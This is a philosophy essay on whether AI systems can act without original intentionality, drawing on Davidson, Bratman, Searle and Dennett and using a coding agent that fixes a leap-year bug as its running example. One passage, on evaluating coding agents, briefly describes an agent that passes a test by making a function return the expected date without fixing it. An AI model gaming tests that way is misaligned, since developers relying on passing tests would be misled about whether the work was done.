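# Does Artificial Agency Require Intentionality? Original Content, Derived Content and Internal Mental States

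## Agency, intentionality and mental states

Agency is the capacity to act, as opposed to having something happen to one. Philosophers have usually held that a person acts when her beliefs, desires and intentions bring about what she does. Each of these mental states is about something, a property called intentionality. Many philosophers hold that machines lack intentionality, or have it only because people read meaning into them. If this view and the usual account of agency are both right, no machine acts.

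Computer scientists talk as if the opposite were settled. Russell and Norvig's textbook defines artificial intelligence as the study of agents that take in percepts and perform actions. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), calls this premise entirely undefended. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, looked for a middle position, in which an artificial agent needs internal mental states of a particular kind but not the full intentionality of human thought. Whether that position holds up depends on what "full intentionality" includes and which internal states an agent can still have without part of it.

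Suppose a programmer's project fails an automated test, which checks that a function gives the right date for the day after 28 February in a leap year. She tells a language model agent, which is a language model connected to tools such as a file editor and a command line, to make the test pass. The agent opens the test file and then the function, runs the test, reads the error message and writes a short plan: the function ignores leap years, so add a check and run the test again. It changes four lines, and the test passes.

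Systems of this kind routinely do such work over many steps. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, recorded 22,714 runs by two coding agents on real software projects, with a median of 52 steps per run.

When a coding agent edits a function to make a failing test pass, it is unclear whether the agent fixed the function or only produced text that happened to alter a file. A printer also turns instructions into output, but nobody credits it with writing the letter. The edit may have been an action because one state inside the system represented the test as failing, another had the passing test as its goal, and the two together produced the edit. Those states may also need to be conscious, or to have meaning independently of the people who built and use the system. Alternatively, none of this may be necessary, and it may be enough that the system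 directs its interactions with the project towards a result. Describing the system with verbs such as "plan" does not settle which of these conditions agency requires.

### Aboutness, content and attitudes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines its subject as the power of minds and mental states to be about, represent or stand for things, properties and states of affairs. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874. The word goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and the image behind it is a bow aimed at a target, with the mind as the bow. Hopes, fears, memories and loves all have intentionality, so it has little to do with intending, which is one particular mental state, that of being set on doing something. A programmer's hope that a test will pass is about the test, even if she intends to do nothing but wait.

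An intentional state can be about something that does not exist. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if both exist, but a person can love Anna Karenina, a fictional character. Similarly, a coding agent may call a library function that does not exist. If something inside the agent was about that function, it had no real target.

A state's content is what the state is about, together with what would make it correct. On a sunny day, the belief that today is sunny is true, but the belief that today is hot may be false, because the two beliefs have different contents. A state with content can therefore be wrong, or misrepresent, and many philosophers treat this possibility as a test of whether something represents at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) shows why error is hard to explain, using the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and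 thinks there is a cat. On the crudest theory of content, a state represents whatever causes it. Since a fox caused Joan's state, its content becomes "a cat or a small fox", and she has made no mistake. Any workable theory has to allow for her being wrong.

The same applies to the coding agent. Before opening the function, it might be in a state that somehow represents the fault as lying in the calendar library, when the fault is really in the leap-year check. To call that state mistaken, we need a reason to attribute this content to it rather than the vaguer content that something is wrong somewhere in the date code. Calling the state a representation does not supply that reason.

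Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes, states whose content can be given by a that-clause, as in "Ava believes that Lionel Jospin is a Socialist." Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes the proposition from the attitude towards it. One person may believe that it is hot outside, another may want it to be, and a third may give it a probability of one half. Predicting behaviour requires knowing both the proposition and the attitude. A researcher who finds that the concepts "delete" and "test" are active inside a coding agent does not yet know whether the agent represents that it should delete the test or that it should not. Even if the researcher finds a whole proposition, such as that the test passes, the attitude still matters, because an agent that believes the test passes will stop working, while one that has this as a goal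 and believes the test fails will continue.

Attitudes can also be dormant. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Philosophers call such a belief dispositional, and they call a judgement that is active at the moment occurrent. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, the weights (the numerical values set by training) would encode dispositional attitudes, and the activations (the values computed for a particular input) would encode occurrent ones. The coding agent's lasting understanding of leap years would then be in its weights, and its current judgement about this function would be in its activations.

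### Three demands in one phrase

"Full intentionality" combines three separate demands on an agent's states. Their content must be original, meaning that it does not derive from anyone's use or interpretation. The states must be propositional attitudes, and on some views they must also be conscious. These demands are often treated together because a waking human's beliefs meet all three, but other states meet only some of them.

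A street map has content, so it can be wrong, for example if it shows a bridge that a flood has carried away. But it has that content because people drew it and read it in a certain way, so Longin counts maps among the things whose intentionality is external. A map also lacks the structure of a sentence and feels nothing. Content therefore does not require original intentionality, sentence structure or feeling. A line in a bug report stating that the function ignores leap years does express a complete proposition, but its meaning also comes from the way people write and read it.

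When something small and dark moves past a frog, a state arises in its visual system and its tongue shoots out. Nobody designed that state as a signal or consults it as one, so any content it has is original rather than derived. Teleological theories, which ground content in biological function, try to identify this content by asking what the state did for the frog's ancestors. On Ruth Millikan's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the state represents that there is frog food here now, because the mechanism behind the tongue was selected for catching food. Other candidates are that there is a fly, or that there is a small, dark, moving object. A theorist needs a that-clause to state any of these contents, but the frog can be in the state without having a concept of food or of flies. As Egan points out in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive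 Science*, Karen Neander, another defender of the approach, restricted her theory to low-level non-conceptual cognition. So the frog plausibly has original content without having beliefs in the ordinary sense, and the argument for this does not appeal to consciousness. It does assume that some teleological theory is right, which is disputed.

The sleeper's belief about Paris shows that the remaining two are distinct. It is a full propositional attitude with original content, but it is not conscious while she sleeps. A defender of the consciousness requirement can reply that the sleeper would consciously judge the matter if someone woke her, but this changes the requirement from one about the state that produces an action to one about the kind of being that has the state.

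Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, find that few theories of belief require consciousness in either form. Eric Schwitzgebel's is an exception. He counts dispositions to have conscious experiences among the things that make up a belief, so a machine with all the right behaviour and thought but no experience would be a borderline believer. Against such views, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine aliens making contact. People could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. The example is good but not decisive, because someone who thinks belief requires consciousness can say that people who attributed beliefs to the aliens would also be presuming that they were conscious.

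Keeping the demands separate limits what an objection to the coding agent can show. A critic who observes that the words in its plan got their meaning from human writers raises a doubt about where the content came from. That doubt does not bear on the form of the agent's states or on whether the agent is conscious. Someone who says that the agent has only patterns of activation and nothing like a belief is disputing form, and the frog example gives us reason to question how much agency depends on form.

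### From thermostats to coding agents

The same few systems recur as examples in arguments about artificial agency. The simplest is the thermostat, which switches the heating on and off as the temperature crosses a set point. Chalmers grants it representations (the temperature is now 60 degrees) and goals (the temperature is 70 degrees), in a stretched sense that requires no mind. A rule-based program, such as an expert system for planning a production process, follows rules that a developer wrote in advance.

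Developers give a reinforcement learner a numerical reward and a learning procedure instead of such rules, and it learns by trial and error to favour the outputs that bring more reward. Wong describes the result as sensitivity to the instrumental value of outputs, meaning their value as a means to something else, and takes this as some reason to say that the system has goals of its own.

A language model is a neural network that learns from large quantities of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Developers usually train it further on human feedback, often by reinforcement learning. A language model agent adds a surrounding program that feeds the model observations, stores its notes and carries out its commands. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent kept a record of its observations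 in plain English and used it to plan its day. One agent began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and it went round the town inviting residents and asking what they would like to do at the party.

In that design, the best candidates for the agent's beliefs and desires are sentences in a file that anyone can open. For the agent that fixes the leap-year function, the candidates are in both its written transcript and the model's activations, and the two may conflict.

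### Whether a system acts, and when

Most philosophy of action starts from the contrast between a person's actions and her mere bodily movements. For example, she may raise her hand to greet a friend, or her hand may rise because a magnetic pulse stimulated her brain. Wong calls explaining this contrast the problem of action. A prior question, which he calls the problem of agenthood, is whether the system can act at all. Philosophers have mostly skipped this question because nobody seriously doubts that healthy adult humans are agents, but we can't assume the same of infants, insects or software.

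These two questions are easy to confuse. We can distinguish the coding agent's usual outputs, such as the four-line edit, from those caused by a fault, such as a file cut short when the connection dropped. This distinction resembles the one between acting and having something happen to you, but as Wong observes of a similar case, being able to draw it does not show that the system is active in any substantial way when it works normally. A washing machine's spin cycle is different from its falling down the stairs, but that does not make the spin cycle an action. The two questions are still partly related, because nobody can judge whether a system is an agent without some idea of which of its behaviours would be actions if it were one.

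Wong distinguishes two approaches to finding out whether a system is an agent. In the architectural approach, one starts with clear cases of agents, identifies the internal organisation that gives them the capacity to act, and looks for that organisation in other systems. Philosophers who require a faculty of reason take this approach, as do physiologists who require central control rather than reflex and biologists who require a living, self-maintaining body. In the behavioural approach, one observes what a system does and considers whether it makes sense only as the behaviour of an agent. Turing's imitation game is an example, as is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals.

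Judging agency by architecture favours systems that resemble us, and may exclude designs that could support agency in some other way. Judging it by behaviour includes too much. Heider and Simmel (1944) showed that people readily see agents in geometric shapes moving on a screen. Dennett's answer is that the intentional stance is justified only where simpler explanations miss something, and a thermostat can be understood just by knowing what it is designed to do. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, still worries that this test makes agency depend largely on the observer. Wong argues that people would stop attributing agency to a system, however well it behaved, if they learned that nothing in its workings could plausibly support the attribution. He concludes that any verdict has to draw on both architecture and behaviour.

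His own test case was ChatGPT. In one experiment that he cites, people judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time and real humans to be human 67 per cent of the time. He thought researchers remained unconvinced of ChatGPT's agency partly because it did badly on abstract visual puzzles known as ARC and partly because nobody understood how its architecture produced its answers. The first reason is now much weaker, because later models do far better on the original version of the puzzles, but the second still holds.

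Coding agents illustrate the gap between behaviour and inner workings. Developers rank them almost entirely by whether the final code passes the tests, but Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) object in *What Resolve Rate Hides* that two agents can reach the same result by very different processes. For example, one agent might find that a date function lacks a leap-year check, while another tries edits more or less blindly until the test passes, or simply makes the function return the date that the test expects. Shu and colleagues compare the logs of such runs, sorting every step into one of nine types and flagging habits such as searching in circles or skipping verification. This method can distinguish between agents that pass the same tests, but the logs still record behaviour rather than inner workings.

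Silva and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations at a given moment and predict some property of the code it is working on. The best probe for whether the current code passes its tests scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes for the outcome of later edits beat chance up to roughly 25 steps ahead, and probes trained on shuffled labels dropped to 0.5. The activations therefore contain information about the program and about the likely outcome of later edits. Some of this information may only reflect the task's difficulty, since easy tasks are more likely to end well and a model may represent how easy a task is. A probe can also detect information that the agent never uses. The leap-year fix counts as an action because of what the agent represented only if that representation helped cause the edit.

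## Acting from beliefs, desires and intentions

The view that an agent needs propositional attitudes owes most to Donald Davidson. When he published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), now the first paper in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), many philosophers held that a reason could not cause anything. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they would have denied that "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" cites the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Davidson's paper changed this opinion, and the causal view has dominated the philosophy of action since.

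### The primary reason

Davidson explains an action by a pair of states that he calls its primary reason. One is a pro attitude, which is a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, such as a want, an urge, a moral principle, a social convention or a passing fancy. The other is a belief that the action is of that kind. A programmer runs a test because she wants to find out whether her function works and believes that running the test will tell her. Together, the two states rationalise her action, meaning that they show what appealed to her about it. Her reason need not be a good one. If she wrongly believes that the test covers leap years, that belief still helps explain why she ran it.

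A primary reason explains an action only under some descriptions. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action. His wish to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler. Similarly, an agent that repairs a date function also changes the file's time stamp in the same edit. Having a reason for the repair would not give it a reason for changing the time stamp.

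Davidson also held that the two states cause the action, which his opponents rejected. They thought that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern. For example, a driver approaching a turn knows that he ought to signal and that raising his arm is the way to do it, and he raises his arm. Davidson, who took the case from A. I. Melden, replied that this leaves open why the driver raised it. He had a reason to signal, but he may have been waving to a friend. If he was signalling, he raised his arm because he had that reason, and Davidson argued that his opponents had no account of this "because". A theory of acting for a reason has to explain that word, but someone might still find a non-causal account of it, so Davidson's argument is a challenge more than a proof.

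### Causes that go astray

A person's beliefs and desires can cause the outcome they want without the person bringing it about intentionally. Davidson discussed this problem in "Freedom to Act" (1973), starting with an example from Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at someone he wants to kill and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong had proposed that a person does something intentionally only if events roughly follow the course laid out in their reasoning, in this case from the trigger to the bullet to the wound. The killer's plan did not include the pigs, so on this proposal he did not kill the man intentionally.

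Davidson was unsure whether Armstrong's proposal could deal with the pigs, but he was sure that a worse problem remained, because the chain of causes can also go wrong inside the agent. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This belief and this want so unnerve him that his hold loosens. He did not choose to let go or do it intentionally, even though the belief and the want that would rationalise letting go caused it. Requiring that he also want to loosen his hold does not help, because that want might also cause the loosening by unnerving him.

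Causal theorists therefore say that the belief and the pro attitude must cause the action in the right way. Davidson despaired of spelling out what the right way is, but he kept the theory, since we can recognise that the climber's case is abnormal without a formula that excludes it. The missing formula matters more, though, when the candidate agent is unfamiliar.

Suppose a coding agent represents a test as failing and has the goal of making it pass. Together, these states cause the agent to produce so much text that the surrounding program runs out of memory and restores an older copy of the file, in which the function happens to be correct. The agent's own states caused the test to pass, but this no more counts as the agent repairing the function than the climber's case counts as him dropping his partner. So an experiment showing that a change to an internal state also changes the edit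 would establish causation, but researchers would still need to examine how the state led to the edit.

### Intentions as commitments

In 1963 Davidson thought that intentions needed no separate place in the theory. On this view, saying that James went to church with the intention of pleasing his mother only described his going to church more fully, and "intention" did not name a state. Davidson later changed his mind, because a person may intend to build a squirrel house without having deliberated about it or ever acting on the intention, and then there is no action to redescribe. He came to regard intending as the basic notion, on which acting intentionally depends.

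Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), explained that people need intentions because they have limited time to think and must coordinate what they do today with what they will do next week. An intention is a commitment that settles a question, so that later deliberation can build on the answer. A programmer can rationally want both to repair a function on Tuesday and to spend Tuesday at the beach. Once she intends to repair it, she has to work out how. She also stops considering plans that would keep her from her desk, and she does not reopen the question unless something relevant changes.

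A coding agent might have goals without having commitments of this kind. It may write that it will add a leap-year check and run the test again. Those words express an intention in Bratman's sense only if something in the agent holds it to the plan and limits what it considers at later steps. If it works out what to do afresh at each step, and the plan in the transcript doesn't constrain it, it has at most a goal.

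### An argument against machine action

The theory of action and the doubts about machine intentionality combine into a short argument.

1. To act, a system must have beliefs and desires that cause what it does.
2. Those beliefs and desires must have original content.
3. No AI system has states with original content.
4. Therefore no AI system acts.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Premise 1 concerns the form of an agent's states, and premise 2 concerns where their content comes from. Neither premise includes consciousness, although someone who thinks belief requires consciousness will read it into premise 1. The support for premise 3 comes from the dispute over original and derived intentionality.

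*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) reports that Swanepoel (2021) takes agents to be entities that can do things with intent, which she thinks requires mental states such as beliefs and desires. This is a threshold view, on which a system either meets the conditions for agency or fails them. Symons and Abumusab (2024) prefer to study agency as having several dimensions and degrees. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil keep a threshold because people treat an agent differently from a system with a few agent-like qualities. For example, we trust agents with responsibilities, whereas we only rely on machines. But they think Swanepoel bases her threshold on humans, and they look for conditions that do not depend on having mental states.

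Longin connects the first two premises. He reads Davidson's theory as requiring intentionality that emerges from the system itself. He holds that no current design has it, whether developers write the rules, let the system learn them or combine the two. His reason is that states given from outside do not cause an action in the same way as internal ones.

This confuses where a cause is with where its content came from. A developer may write the number 29 into a program as the length of February in a leap year. She gives the number its meaning, but it is inside the program and helps determine every date the program computes. Requiring that an agent's own states cause its behaviour does not by itself settle where those states got their content. Premise 2 may be true, but it needs an argument from outside the theory of action.

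### What Davidson required of a machine

Davidson's views on whether machines could think do not amount to premise 2. He saw no reason in principle why an artefact could not believe, desire, intend and act as a person does. Neither its origin nor its materials ruled this out, though some of his other requirements were severe. He remarked that discovering that a friend was made of silicon would not change his mind about the friend's mental powers.

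In 1990 Davidson examined Alan Turing's test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer. He simplified it by leaving out the person and asking only whether the remaining object thinks. Suppose it answers questions in good English and seems to know about the world. The interrogator can conclude that thought is responsible for the answers, but it may have been the programmer's thought. The programmer may have connected the words with things in the world and given the machine only rules for connecting words with other words. The answers would then mean something, but the machine would mean nothing by them. To find out whether the machine means anything by its words, the interrogator has to see how they depend on objects and events that both of them can observe, and typed messages alone don't show this.

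Even observing the machine at work might not be enough to show that it has thoughts. Davidson imagined a computer with sensors that produces the sentence "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range. He denied that the computer means dog by the word if its designers simply gave it this disposition and it has never had any dealings with dogs. He held that thought requires a history of learning from causal contact with things, and he applied this requirement to living beings too. If lightning struck a log in a swamp and by chance produced an exact physical copy of him, the copy would seem to recognise his friends, but it would have no thoughts because it would lack such a history.

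He also held that having one belief requires having many others, and that having one desire requires having other desires that can compete with it. A computer can tell a traveller that a flight leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8.30, but it does not know this unless it also knows what a flight is, where Turin is and that Tuesday is a day of the week.

Davidson's requirement of a history excludes some of what premise 2 excludes, since on both views a machine doesn't gain thoughts merely because its programmer understands the symbols. But Davidson also held that states nobody could interpret would not be thoughts, and that the only test for thought is whether a human interpreter can make sense of them. Believers in original intentionality hold that there is a fact about what a person means even if no interpreter could discover it. Daniel Dennett, who sorted philosophers by their views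 on this question in the 1980s, listed Davidson with himself among the doubters. That is fair, though the swamp case shows that Davidson did not fit easily in that group. A defender of the four-step argument can cite Davidson's theory of action for premise 1 but cannot cite him for premise 2 as it stands.

Davidson's best example for the defender is a heat-seeking missile. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he imagines an observer who can explain the missile's path only by supposing that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. The observer may be justified, but he is wrong, because the missile's movements are due to the beliefs and desires of the people who built it. Davidson thinks this explanation is better because it does not credit the missile with the wide range of behaviour that a thinking creature must be capable of. His reason is different from the thought behind premise 2, that an artefact's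 apparent attitudes really belong to its makers, although the example seems to suggest it.

That explanation is also harder to give for a coding agent. The missile's builders wanted it to hit aeroplanes and believed that following heat would achieve this. When a coding agent traces a failing test to a missing leap-year check, its developers may have no beliefs about that function. Their general aim of building a useful agent does not explain why it changed those four lines. Whether the agent's symbols get their meaning from people is a separate question.

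### Programs with beliefs by name

From the late 1980s, computer scientists built software based on Bratman's account, using what they called the belief-desire-intention architecture. Such a program keeps separate stores for data about its surroundings, for goals and for the plans it has adopted. It also has a library of ready-made plans, each marked with the goal it serves and the conditions in which it applies. To repair the date function, it would go through a loop.

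1. It updates its beliefs. It reads the test result and records that the leap-year test fails.
2. It generates options. It searches the library for plans that serve its goal in these conditions, and finds that it could edit the function or restore an older version.
3. It commits. It selects the edit, adds it to its store of intentions and sets aside plans that conflict with it.
4. It executes the next step of the plan.
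5. It reconsiders. It drops the intention if the test now passes or if the repair has become impossible, and otherwise keeps it and returns to the start of the loop.

Designers have to decide how readily the program reconsiders its intentions. If it reconsiders everything on each pass, it spends its time deliberating, but if it never does, it may keep editing a function that a colleague has already fixed. Bratman had described the same problem in people with limited time.

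There is some evidence that the record that the test fails counts as a belief for the purposes of premise 1. The record changes when the test result changes, it can be wrong, and it combines with a goal to select a plan. The name in the code is not evidence, because a developer could rename the store "x17" and the program would run exactly as before. A developer can also inspect each step of practical reasoning from the record to the edit, which leaves little room for anything like the climber's nerves, and in this respect the program meets the causal condition more clearly than any person does.

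The program lacks the breadth of related beliefs that Davidson requires. It may hold a few dozen records about tests and files, but none about what a year is or why anyone would want a correct date. Davidson allowed that such a system can contain representations of information, and even of ends and strategies, but denied that the system itself has the information or the ends. A symbol can represent something for the designer without representing it for the device. The record is therefore belief-like at most, and by Davidson's standard the program does not satisfy premise 1, regardless of whether its content is original.

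It is unclear how broad a thinker's beliefs must be. Davidson gave no list of the beliefs required, and he thought it made most sense to treat thoughtfulness as a matter of degree, as in a growing child. A language model that can explain what a flight is, where Turin is and which day follows Monday has much of the surrounding information that the flight computer lacked, or at least produces the sentences that express it. But nobody wrote its internal states to serve as beliefs, goals and intentions, so it is much harder to trace how those states lead to action than it was in the older programs.

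### Infants, animals and habits

If acting requires beliefs and desires, and having these requires as much as Davidson thought, then the theory excludes far more than machines. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil object that a threshold like Swanepoel's leaves out most animals and so cannot describe agents in general. Longin adds that it also excludes children, and much of what adults do, because most daily actions are automatic.

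Davidson accepted much of this. He thought that a week-old infant is no more a rational creature than a snail is, although the infant will probably become rational. His main example was Norman Malcolm's story of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves unseen into a maple, and the dog barks up the oak. Malcolm thought we could plainly say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak. But the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and Davidson asked whether the dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. In a person, these are different beliefs. Nothing seems to settle which of them the dog has, or whether it has the concept of a tree at all.

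Davidson thought these points made it likely only that there can't be much thought without language. To reach the stronger conclusion that there can be none, he argued that having a belief requires having the concept of belief, which in turn requires language. His reason for the first step is that a believer must be able to grasp that it might be mistaken. Murphy, in teaching notes titled *Donald Davidson*, illustrates this with a male wasp that copulates with an orchid shaped like a female wasp. A man who did something similar could discover that he had been wrong, but the wasp could not.

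For the second step, Murphy imagines two monkeys that scream when they see a lion. One day, in poor light, one of them responds to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other now has an example of a wrong response, and the pair could develop a way of marking it as wrong. A lone monkey could be harmed by lions, but on Davidson's view it could never think that it had made a mistake.

Both steps are open to doubt. *Communication and Rational Responsiveness* (2007) restates them as the claims that thought requires the concept of objectivity and that this concept requires linguistic communication with someone else, and it calls both claims controversial. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, points out that "the concept of belief" could mean what psychologists study as theory of mind, a grasp that there is an objective reality, or something in between, such as an ability to attribute mental states.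 On the first, most demanding reading, it is hard to see why every believer needs the concept, since a small child may speak and act sensibly before she understands that other people can have false beliefs. If a rough sense of an objective world is enough, the first step is easier to accept, but it is less obvious that only language could provide that sense.

Donald Weiss presses the second point with a story that Davidson discusses. Arthur is a kind of superdog from another planet who hatches alone on Earth and has no language. He heats a piece of shiny metal and hammers it, but it does not flatten, even when he tries again more carefully. He paces about, sits still for a quarter of an hour, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Arthur seems to have recognised, with nobody there to correct him, that something he took to be true of metals was not true of this one. A follower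 of Davidson could say that Arthur merely tried one thing after another, but that would leave his long pause and sudden change of method unexplained.

The causal theory of action does not depend on the outcome. Someone can hold that beliefs and desires cause actions and also agree with many philosophers of biology that animals have simple versions of both. Davidson himself conceded that explaining animal behavior by beliefs and desires works, and that we often have no better explanation. So the objection about animals and infants counts more against his theory of belief, and any threshold that relies on it, than against premise 1.

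If Davidson's language requirement is right, it does not obviously favour animals over machines. A dog fails it because it has no language, but a coding agent at least produces and responds to language. An observer can also watch how the agent's words vary with files and test results that both can inspect. This comes closer to Davidson's conditions for interpreting a machine than a typed conversation about dogs would, but he would still require the agent to have the right kind of history.

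Habit raises a separate difficulty, because a driver who changes gear without thinking about it still seems to act. The usual reply is that the theory does not require deliberation. Davidson counted momentary urges among the pro attitudes, and he allowed that people can intend things without reasoning about them first. The driver wants to keep the car moving smoothly and believes that changing gear will do it, even if neither thought crosses her mind.

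A reply of this kind must be right if even deliberate thinking depends on processes that are not deliberate. In a chapter on technology and the human mind, Frankish argues that reflective reasoning consists of intentional actions, such as asking oneself a question in inner speech, and that fast, automatic processes produce each of these actions. If nothing with an automatic origin could be an action, then on his account working through a problem would not be an action either.

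However, this reply makes it harder to distinguish habitual actions from the climber's case. Davidson suggested that the climber's case differs from a normal one because a normal action is caused through a course of practical reasoning. But the driver is not aware of any such reasoning when changing gear, and the climber's hold does not loosen through it either. One difference is that the driver will feel a missed gear and correct it, while the climber's fingers would open whether or not this served his purpose. If the difference lies there, then a habit is an action partly because the agent keeps adjusting it to a goal. A coding agent does something similar when it reruns the test after each edit and revises its code if the test still fails.

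## Original and derived intentionality

An encyclopedia contains information about thousands of things, but only because people wrote it and use it to find things out. John Haugeland discussed the distinction between original and derived intentionality, and Daniel Dennett developed the encyclopedia example in the 1980s. Suppose engineers load the whole encyclopedia into a computer and turn its index into a program that answers typed questions. The system is still a tool, even if a naive user might think a person was replying. Its answers are about Turin or leap years only because people use it to learn about them. Even its goal of answering correctly came from people.

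A chess program seems more independent, since its goal is to beat the person using it. Some of its internal states represent the current position, and others represent possible continuations. But it is natural to say that the program is only a toy, and that its states are about chess because chess players built it and play against it. Such reasoning has persuaded many philosophers that no artefact could have the sort of intentionality that people have. Dennett rejects this conclusion and calls the reasoning a persuasive theme, not really an argument. He is right that the examples alone do not establish the conclusion. Someone could accept what was said about the encyclopedia and the chess program and still doubt that it applies to a coding agent.

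The distinction between original and derived intentionality concerns where content comes from, which is only one of the three requirements for full intentionality. The argument against machine action relies on the distinction in two premises, that action requires original content and that no AI system has it.

### Borrowed meaning and mere metaphor

John Searle, the best-known defender of the distinction, recognised a third category. In a dissertation on Searle, Jafarov (2019) lists the three as intrinsic (Searle's word for original), derived and as-if intentionality. A programmer's belief that a test fails has intrinsic intentionality, while the sentence "the test fails" in her bug report has only derived intentionality. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle grounds the meaning of language in the more basic intentionality of the mind or brain.

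As-if intentionality differs from original and derived intentionality because it is only a convenient metaphor. A biochemistry textbook may describe an enzyme as correcting its own errors, but the enzyme does not want to be accurate, and nobody uses it as a sign for anything. The enzyme is therefore not about anything, unlike a sentence, which really is about something even though its intentionality is derived.

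Derived and as-if intentionality are easy to confuse in descriptions of machines. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, gives the example of an automatic door that "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell. He thinks people talk this way because tools extend human purposes, but that the door knows nothing. If a coding agent writes that a date function ignores leap years, Searle could agree that the sentence is about the function, because its words have their usual English meaning. It would not follow that the agent has a belief about the function, even one with derived content. On his view, "the agent believes that the function ignores leap years" would be only a metaphor. The causal theory of action requires a belief, so a meaningful sentence in the agent's transcript is not enough to satisfy it.

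### The Chinese room

Searle's argument responded to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. Most people will say that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story does not mention it. Schank's programs could give such answers by using stored information about restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the machine literally understood the story. Searle used "strong AI" for the general claim that a computer with the right program really has a mind.

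To test this claim, Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese. People pass him two more batches, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and for handing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he returns answers. He becomes so good at following the rules that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from those of a native speaker. They also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about these equally well. He understands the English stories but not a word of the Chinese ones. With the Chinese stories, he has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, so running the program cannot be enough for understanding.

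In 2001, Robert Damper dismissed the thought experiment because no program had such abilities, comparing the imagined program to science fiction. Language models have since made that objection obsolete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, ChatGPT could readily explain in 2024 what a hamburger is and how it differs from the word "hamburger". This does not refute Searle, because he assumes from the start that the program's answers are perfect.

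In 1984 Searle stated the general point as an argument about syntax, the form of symbols, and semantics, their meaning.

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself does not constitute semantics and is not sufficient for it.
4. Therefore programs by themselves do not constitute minds and are not sufficient for them.

The Chinese room is meant to support the third premise. Several critics reply that a running computer is more than syntax, because it is a physical system whose states cause other states. David Chalmers makes this point with a parody in which recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The conclusion is absurd because the baker uses flour and an oven as well as a recipe.

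Searle had already argued in 1980 that the machine's other causal properties are irrelevant to the program. The same program could run without them on a system of water pipes, or in the head of someone who had memorised it. This is a good answer to anyone who credits the program alone with understanding, but not to someone who thinks that a particular running machine, with particular connections to the world, has states with content.

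Searle accepted that machines could think. He said that brains are machines, and he allowed that people might build an artificial thinker by duplicating the brain's relevant causal powers. His argument shows at most that a program by itself is not enough. To conclude that no AI system has original content, a defender of the argument must also claim that AI systems have nothing relevant besides their programs.

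In the 1990s Searle made a stronger claim, that computation exists only relative to an observer. He suggested that some pattern in the movements of a wall's molecules matches the structure of the word processor WordStar, so an observer could say that the wall is running WordStar. If he is right, whether something is a computer depends on us, and computation cannot explain how anything has content independently of us. Ned Block and others reply that a computer would have gone through different states if its input had been different, and that a pattern someone happens to find in a wall does not support such predictions. This seems right. If the leap-year test had passed, the coding agent's internal states would have been different whether or not anyone was interpreting them. But this shows only that the agent really computes, and leaves open whether its states are about anything.

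### The room as a whole, and its surroundings

Supporters of the systems reply say that the man in Searle's Chinese room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that if the man memorised the rules and did every calculation in his head, he would contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

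In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), the computer scientist John McCarthy objects to this answer. He calls the man Mr Hyde and the process he runs in his head Dr Jekyll, and says that Jekyll understands Chinese even though Hyde does not, provided that some other conditions for understanding are met. David Cole supports a similar view by imagining a longer conversation, in which people outside ask in Chinese how tall the speaker is, where he lives and what he had for breakfast. The answers would not be Searle's, because his own memories and beliefs would play no part in them. So if running the program does create someone who understands Chinese, that person is not Searle.

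Searle thinks the systems reply multiplies minds without reason. He says the supposed Chinese subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He adds that his stomach also processes information at some level of description, and nobody says it understands anything. The comparison is weak because a stomach cannot hold a conversation. The systems reply does show that the man's ignorance of Chinese does not settle whether anything in the room understands it, but Searle is right that the reply does not establish that anything does.

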